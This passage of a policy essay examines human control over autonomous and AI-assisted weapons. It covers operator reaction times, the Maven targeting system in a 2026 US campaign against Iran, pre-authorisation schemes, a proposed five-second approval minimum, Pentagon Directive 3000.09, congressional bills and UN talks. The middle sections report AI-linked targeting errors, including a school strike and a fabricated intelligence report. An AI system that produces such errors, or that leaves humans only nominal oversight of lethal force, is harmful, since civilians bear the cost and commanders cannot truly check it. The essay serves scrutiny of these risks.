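Armed forces could try to extend the argument from shooting down missiles to attacking targets of their own choice. Scharre thinks it may still be possible in many applications to keep human approval "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay". A person would only have to authorise the target, since homing missiles and torpedoes already guide themselves.

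If approval takes 5 seconds, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second comes 1.5 kilometres closer in that time, while an attacker running at 5 metres per second covers 25 metres. Scharre concludes that the delay would be marginal against people on foot and calls the military value of fully autonomous weapons against them "questionable, at best".

Scharre thinks the pace of attack could rise if an enemy uses autonomous weapons that arrive in large numbers and coordinate their movements. People may then be too slow in more situations than they are now. Even so, he expects that a person could often supervise the defending weapon and stop it, provided that communications hold.

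A separate argument for autonomous attack is that an enemy may jam the link to an uncrewed aircraft, so that its operator can't approve anything however much time there is. ARI calls this the strongest operational case for removing the human, but also notes that nobody can recall a weapon whose link is jammed, so a mistake is harder to stop. This argument doesn't depend on human reaction time, so the evidence about nerves, muscles and judgement can't support it. Scharre suggests that a force could put the operator in a nearby vehicle with a short-range link that is harder to jam.

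Bode and Watts are less concerned with the argument's logic than with the habits it creates. They believe that decades of air defence have made a reduced human role seem normal, though no government announced this as a policy. Engineers automated one task after another through upgrades, and operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it. Bode and Watts think states now treat this as an acceptable form of human control, and that this acceptance undercuts United Nations talks on a stricter standard for new weapons.

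American law offers some support for their view. According to Bode and Watts, the United States has since 1987 required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. They cite Hawley's view that the law has had little effect on how the Army develops and operates air-defence systems. A crew can seem to meet the requirement by sitting at the console of a weapon in automatic mode.

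The claim that a norm has emerged is harder to prove. Bode and Watts infer it from what the weapons can do, and they acknowledge that their public sources are incomplete and that armed forces keep their rules of engagement secret. A weapon with an automatic mode may be operated mostly in manual mode. C-RAM is also a counterexample. It came into use after the Patriot shootdowns and kept human approval for each target, although Scharre thinks it could in theory complete engagements safely and lawfully by itself.

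Even if the norm exists, that is no reason to think the argument carries over to attack. The justification for an automatic gun on a ship depends on a missile being seconds away, so it doesn't apply when the ship's own side picks the target and the time.

### AI-assisted target lists in 2026

The war between the United States and Iran made this an active dispute. In the campaign that began on 28 February 2026, which the US military called Operation Epic Fury, Maven combined intelligence from many sources and suggested targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the strikes and that in March it became a *program of record*, a status meant to secure its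 long-term funding.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who headed US forces in the campaign against Iran, said that AI had helped to shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. In 2024 he had said that a destroyer's captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide about a Houthi missile. The missile's speed set that deadline, whereas American commanders in the Iran campaign largely set their own deadlines.

Striking a thousand targets in 24 hours means striking one every 86 seconds on average. We can't infer from this how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. If one person spent half an hour checking each target, 1,000 targets would take roughly 500 hours, or about 63 people working an eight-hour shift. An army can find 63 people or strike fewer targets on the first day, but the captain of a destroyer can't get more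 time before a missile arrives by adding staff.

Supporters of a faster tempo can point to real advantages. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee that Maven's developers had built tools to "amplify human judgment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing that AI helped with targeting cycles, among many other things, and that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" (Good Morning America, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, 2026). The Washington Institute gives an example in which speed protected people without removing anyone's approval. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to 2 or 3 seconds.

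Some targets also limit how long an analyst has to decide. A mobile missile launcher, unlike a building, may drive away or fire while the analyst is still checking it. But the analyst usually has minutes, which is enough time to judge a target if the evidence is good.

A strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that outdated data in the system was the likely cause and that Maven's exact role is still in question. Palantir, which makes Maven, later changed it to recheck the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. Because a school does not move, someone with time to look for newer evidence might have found the error if the data was outdated, but nobody has shown that a slower campaign would have led anyone to look.

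Keating argues more broadly that having a human in the loop does not remove the risk. According to a CNN report that Keating describes, an analyst using AI during the same war produced an entirely false report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air ahead of a planned boarding when someone found the mistake. People made each of the decisions, and none of them was facing an incoming missile.

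Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* explains how human approval can be limited regardless of the length of the window. Software that sifts the data and presents a short list of targets has already narrowed what the person will consider. The person may approve every strike and still have little room for moral judgement, because the system directs their attention towards choosing quickly from the list. Schwarz bases this argument on philosophy and the design of such systems rather than on experiments. It fits the research on automation bias, but the large study of Israeli soldiers found that they trusted human intelligence officers more than a computer, which is a reason not to assume that everyone defers to the list.

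Critics also question what the tempo achieved. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that nearly nine months after the campaign began, Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Cooper says the campaign met its military objectives in less than 40 days. Both can be right, since a campaign can destroy its intended targets without ending the war. Commanders can weigh the benefit of speed against the harm from mistakes, and they can choose to go slower.

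Members of Congress disagree about whether existing practice is enough. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Representative Rob Wittman says he is confident a human is in the loop during strikes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September hearing warned that human approval might not ensure control. These positions are compatible, because a person can approve every strike without having time to examine any of them.

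A bipartisan bill that three House members introduced in July tries to improve the quality of human checks. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This would give the person checking a target independent evidence, which a second look at Maven's screen would not provide. The bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Because of the word "or", a commander could perhaps comply by giving an operator a veto, even if the operator had very little time to use it.

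## Deciding in advance, or guaranteeing a minimum time

A commander who will have no time to judge a target during an engagement can make part of the judgement beforehand, by deciding which targets a weapon may engage automatically, where, when and under what conditions. This is called pre-authorisation. The crew of the imaginary ship did this when they limited their guns to low, fast objects approaching from the north. Under the opposite approach, the operator decides during the engagement, and a law guarantees a minimum number of seconds to do so.

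### The steps of a pre-authorisation

Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, by the retired US general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, describes a commander who lets an autonomous weapon attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour. With some invented details filled in, the commander would have to do the following:

1. Choose the type of target and describe it in terms that the weapon's sensors can measure, such as a vehicle's size, shape and heat.
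2. Draw the boundaries of the area, for example a valley 10 kilometres long.
3. Set the duration, in this case one hour.
4. Set the conditions for activation. A drone must have searched the valley in the last 15 minutes and found no civilians, and the computer must be at least 95 per cent confident of an identification before it fires.
5. Set the conditions for shutdown. The weapon stops when the hour ends, when it leaves the valley or loses its radio link, or when anyone on a named list orders it to.

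In Sheridan's terms, choosing these limits is planning, and putting them into a form the machine can use is teaching. Both happen before the weapon starts, so they take no time from the engagement, and a commander can spend a day on a decision that the machine will carry out in a third of a second. Only the shutdown conditions leave work for after the weapon starts. A clock can stop the weapon when the hour is up, but someone has to watch the valley to notice a convoy of refugees and intervene.

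The drawback is that the commander approves a description of a target without seeing the target itself. The potential harm depends partly on the area and the duration. Suppose four civilian vehicles an hour enter the valley and the computer mistakes one in 100 for an armoured vehicle. The expected number of wrong attacks is the arrival rate times the duration times the error rate, which is 4 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.04 for one hour and 0.96 for a day.

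The commander's information also goes out of date. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour crosses the valley in 12 minutes, so a valley that was empty when the weapon started may be full of people before the hour is over.

### Limits on the weapon and on its surroundings

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) worked out a version of this in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, from a joint project between the International Committee of the Red Cross and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They argue that the core problem is that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so the user who switches it on does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Limits on the type of target, the task, the area and the time reduce this uncertainty. Under their proposed legal test, the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them as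 the laws of war require.

They would also control the surroundings, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out while it operates. This can prevent more mistakes than a better computer would, because even a computer that often mistakes aircraft for missiles cannot do so in empty airspace. But armed forces can seldom clear the airspace of their own aircraft. For example, the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 was returning to base.

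Boulanin and colleagues want both kinds of limit combined with a person who supervises the weapon and can intervene where necessary. No one can intervene in time when the weapon is defending a vehicle against a grenade fired at it, so human control then depends entirely on the limits set beforehand.

### Certifying the target and the weapon

In a 2019 essay in Technology and Society, Mary Cummings says that "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in this debate, is too vague to be useful. She thinks the most meaningful control over offensive weapons is to decide beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions. Her alternative, "meaningful human certification", has two layers. In the first, a senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate. In the second, the manufacturer and the armed forces prove by rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and engage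 that target better than a person could in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

Two accidents illustrate her reasoning. In 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings cites this to show how badly people can identify moving targets in a hurry. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards (460 metres) away, but the maps were faulty and the reviewers missed the error. Planners usually have days or weeks to prepare for a fixed target like this, and Cummings thinks such missions suit autonomous weapons. She gives the Tomahawk cruise missile as an example of an autonomous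 weapon that already meets her standard against well-mapped buildings.

The embassy bombing is a problem for Cummings's proposal because the mistake was made at the stage where people had time to think. She accepts that such mistakes happen and replies that it is at least clear who is accountable. Clear accountability is an advantage over a hurried approval, but it does not protect the people in a building targeted by mistake.

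In 2019 Cummings thought no weapon that relied on machine learning could pass the second layer against moving targets, then or in the near future. She cited a program that recognised a school bus or a fire engine in its normal position but not when it lay on its side, and she described driverless cars as deeply flawed at identifying objects. These remarks describe the technology of 2019. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in a growing number of American cities, and Small Wars Journal cites a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, in which they had fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers did in matched conditions.

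Wesley and Poynton also cite John Murray, a retired general, who recalled that the US Army could pass a tank gunner for telling friend from foe on 80 per cent of a set of flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. However, 80 per cent was a pass mark, not the gunners' average, and neither figure comes from a test with disguised vehicles, smoke and civilian traffic.

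Cummings's standard still applies despite the change in technology because it requires proof under the conditions of use. To be 95 per cent sure that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000, for example, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, in conditions like those where the weapon will be used.

### Commanding instead of controlling

In 2023 the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposed an "advance control directive", in which commanders would record what an autonomous weapon may do in future circumstances. It is meant for operations too fast or too slow for a person to follow attentively. Devitt modelled it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

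The analogy with an advance medical directive explains how someone can be responsible for an act they were not there to approve. It does not hold for consent, because the people near a target have not agreed to any risk, whereas a patient accepts a risk to their own body. A doctor reading the directive may also notice that the patient did not foresee the present situation, but a weapon's computer may not detect that a situation is one its operator did not foresee.

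Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and propose replacing the term "control" with "command". They object that "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. Their model is mission command, which goes back to the Prussian Army. A leader sets out the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that outcome. The leader's four functions are to establish the intent, assign roles, set rules and constraints, and monitor progress. This is close to the management of staff from which Sheridan took the term "supervisory control".

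Mission command works among people because the commander trusts subordinates and they understand the problem. Hepworth and colleagues examine whether machines can meet such principles and, for several of them, answer "yes and no", depending on the machine and its role. The answer affects how much an order can leave unsaid. A lieutenant ordered to stop the vehicles on a road will hold fire if they turn out to be ambulances. A machine needs either a rule about ambulances or enough understanding to infer that exception.

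| Proposal | What people settle beforehand | What a person does during the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and colleagues | Target type, task, area, time and surroundings | Supervises and intervenes where necessary |
| Cummings | That the target is legitimate and that the weapon outperforms a person | Little or nothing once the weapon is on its way |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Purpose, outcome, acceptable risk and constraints | Monitors progress and can change the orders |

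### Targets that appear later

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini raise an objection to all planning-stage control. Their example is the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. This can work for deliberate targeting, where planners already know a target exists and have mapped it. It is much less helpful for dynamic targeting, where a weapon is used against targets that turn up later, because planners never considered those particular targets.

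Amoroso and Tamburrini's second point is that a state owes civilians a duty of care, which it can fulfil only if its agents can still influence what happens. If a weapon runs without restraint once someone has activated it, the state still has that duty but can no longer fulfil it. They are most concerned about loitering weapons, which circle for long periods in search of a target while the situation below changes.

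One reply is to keep the permission narrow. Wesley and Poynton would allow more autonomy against clearly defined military equipment in a bounded area, and would demand the strongest human review where a weapon operates among civilians or selects people as targets. Commanders in their scheme can also stop the weapon at any time. They add that approval at the last moment may be worth little if the operator has been awake for 18 hours and sees only a damaged video feed. This answers part of the objection, because a one-hour limit leaves less time for things to change. But a commander can call off a weapon only if someone is watching and the radio link works.

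Air defence is a harder case for the objection, since every incoming missile is a target that appears later. Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default have a person choose each target, and they rule out full autonomy. But they think a veto may be enough for weapons that protect occupied sites and vehicles, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS. In a footnote they accept that some sudden or saturation attacks may need a response too fast for people to follow. They suggest a special regime for these attacks, with a display that colours each incoming object by its similarity to known projectiles.

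Pre-authorisation is therefore most defensible when the description is so narrow that almost nothing harmless fits it. The Patriot case shows how the description itself can fail. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and they were set in advance, when no missile was approaching.

### A guaranteed five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed the opposite remedy, that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission needed it, but would have to notify Congress. Time-critical defences would be exempt. The exempt systems named in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* include Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles from grenades and anti-tank missiles, and C-RAM, which defends bases.

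Because of these exemptions, the proposal is not open to the objection that some engagements are too short for human approval. The minimum time would apply mainly where the attacker chooses the pace. C-RAM is an odd exemption, though, since its operators already approve each shot.

ARI bases the lower end of its range on the motorway experiment by Lu and colleagues. Participants stopped getting better at placing cars in the correct lane after 3 seconds of viewing, and at counting them after 7 seconds, which are the two times ARI cites. The 3-second figure therefore doesn't rule out learning something useful in less time. Nobody in the experiment watched for five seconds. If the results carried over to a radar screen, an officer with five seconds would know roughly where the contacts were but might not know how many there were.

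The upper end comes from research on combat identification, in which delays of about 10 seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. ARI treats this as the point where waiting starts to do real harm. But the delays in that research left people with outdated positions, whereas an officer who takes 10 seconds to think still has current information if the display keeps updating.

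ARI's third piece of evidence is the loss of the Tornado. Even if ARI's figure of less than 10 seconds were right, the example would fit badly with the proposal. ARI argues that an operator with 10 seconds or less cannot override a machine, which means that an operator with five seconds cannot either. ARI concedes that its proposed minimum "doesn't fix that problem, but it can make a fix possible".

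Five seconds is about ten times as long as a person needs to notice a signal and press a button. It would let an officer who already knows the situation catch an obvious mistake, such as an aircraft reported as descending when its altitude is rising, but it would not reliably be enough to catch anything subtler. The F-15E crew who steered their weapon away from a Serbian church took up to 9 seconds, even though they had a clear picture of a single building.

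How much attention each target gets under the rule also depends on whether the five-second periods can overlap. If five recommendations appear at once and their periods run simultaneously, the officer has one second for each. A stricter version would require five seconds of one person's undivided attention per target. Even then, one officer could approve 1,000 targets, the number American forces struck on the first day of the Iran campaign, in 83 minutes.

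The proposal also does not specify what happens if the operator does nothing for five seconds. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which implies that the weapon should wait for approval. But a weapon that fires after five seconds without a response would also meet the required gap between recommendation and engagement. A bill would have to state which is required.

The exemption for defences has a weakness because it depends on what the target is. ARI intends it only for weapons that engage incoming munitions, not people or aircraft. But the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado, an aircraft, as an incoming missile. An exemption that relied on that classification would have removed the five-second minimum in the case ARI uses to argue for the minimum.

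ARI acknowledges that a delay could be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that fire at machine speed. It also accepts that, besides time, operators need training, a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. Its second proposal is to certify AI systems before the Pentagon buys them, with a document that records each system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Certification resembles the second layer of Cummings's scheme, and Congress could adopt it with or without the five-second delay.

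### Directive 3000.09

American policy already relies heavily on decisions made in advance. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons whose operators can override them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

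Whichever kind a weapon is, the directive requires a design that lets the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require anyone to approve each shot. It sets out which weapons need an extra review by senior officials but does not ban any type, although Lawfare, a national security law publication, explains that people inside and outside the Pentagon often think it does. It also includes some of the limits of a pre-authorisation, because a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator.

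A weapon is exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises it, it protects a crewed ship, vehicle or base against time-critical or saturation attacks, and it selects objects, not people, as targets. The Pentagon has in effect accepted that short engagement times justify an exception for close defence, but it has not extended that reasoning to weapons that go out looking for targets.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). In the usual sense of "in the loop", this contradicts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The two are consistent only if the loop includes the earlier decision to activate the weapon.

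On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision schedule before. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the provisions described above are from the 2023 version.

In June, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied troops. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he thinks Congress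 should put human judgement into law.

The definitions are in dispute too. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software and weapons, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring systems like Maven under the directive, even when a person approves every strike. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions. The choice matters because software can make most of the selection before a person approves the target.

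A supplier can also set limits. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in January to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it in February and March.

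Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a command for these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had issued a memo with deadlines for establishing it, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

### The bills in Congress

The Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act (H.R. 9729), a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would add to Directive 3000.09 without replacing it. The bill calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" and would have the Pentagon identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. It would also require, for five years, that targets be checked against a source that does not come only from AI.

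The bill exempts American missile defences and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. Wesley and Poynton argue that with this exemption Congress accepts that people cannot approve every engagement, and must then decide which missions need approval at the time and which a commander can authorise beforehand. They read "oversight" as allowing advance authorisation. On that reading, a commander who set the limits an hour earlier might comply even if nobody saw the target.

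The exemption is sensible for an incoming grenade or sea-skimming missile, but when it applies to a whole category of weapons, it also covers engagements that leave plenty of time. It would probably have covered both Patriot shootdowns, since the operators believed they were facing missiles. A narrower exemption could depend on how much time a person has left to decide, but the Pentagon would have to measure that time.

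The Senate's annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", or to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. A Senate committee approved the bill, but in June it had not reached the floor. NOTUS pointed out that the text did not define the human judgement it required. A defence secretary would find the phrase harder to remove once it was in law, but operators would still have no definition to follow.

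### The UN talks and the allies

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In 2019 the convention's group of government experts affirmed 11 guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The experts could not agree on what type or degree of human involvement this requires.

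The group has since adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. The new wording fits Amoroso and Tamburrini's view that one rule cannot suit both a ship's gun and a drone over a city. It also makes a fixed minimum such as five seconds harder to agree on, and gives each state more say over what its own circumstances require. In September 2025, 42 states still called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

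NATO allies use different thresholds among themselves:

| State or body | Standard for human involvement |
|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight"; also "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context |
| Netherlands, in the "wider loop" approach | Control by commanders at the planning stage |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |

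None of these standards specifies how much time an operator must have to decide, or whether the system should fire if the operator doesn't respond. An officer with a veto could arguably meet the British standard of "oversight", and a commander who set the limits the day before could meet the American standard of "judgment". Two allied ships could therefore run the same gun in different modes while each followed its own country's policy.

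Allied forces also depend on one another's rules. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado was American, so the aircrew's safety depended on criteria and firing procedures that their own government had not set.
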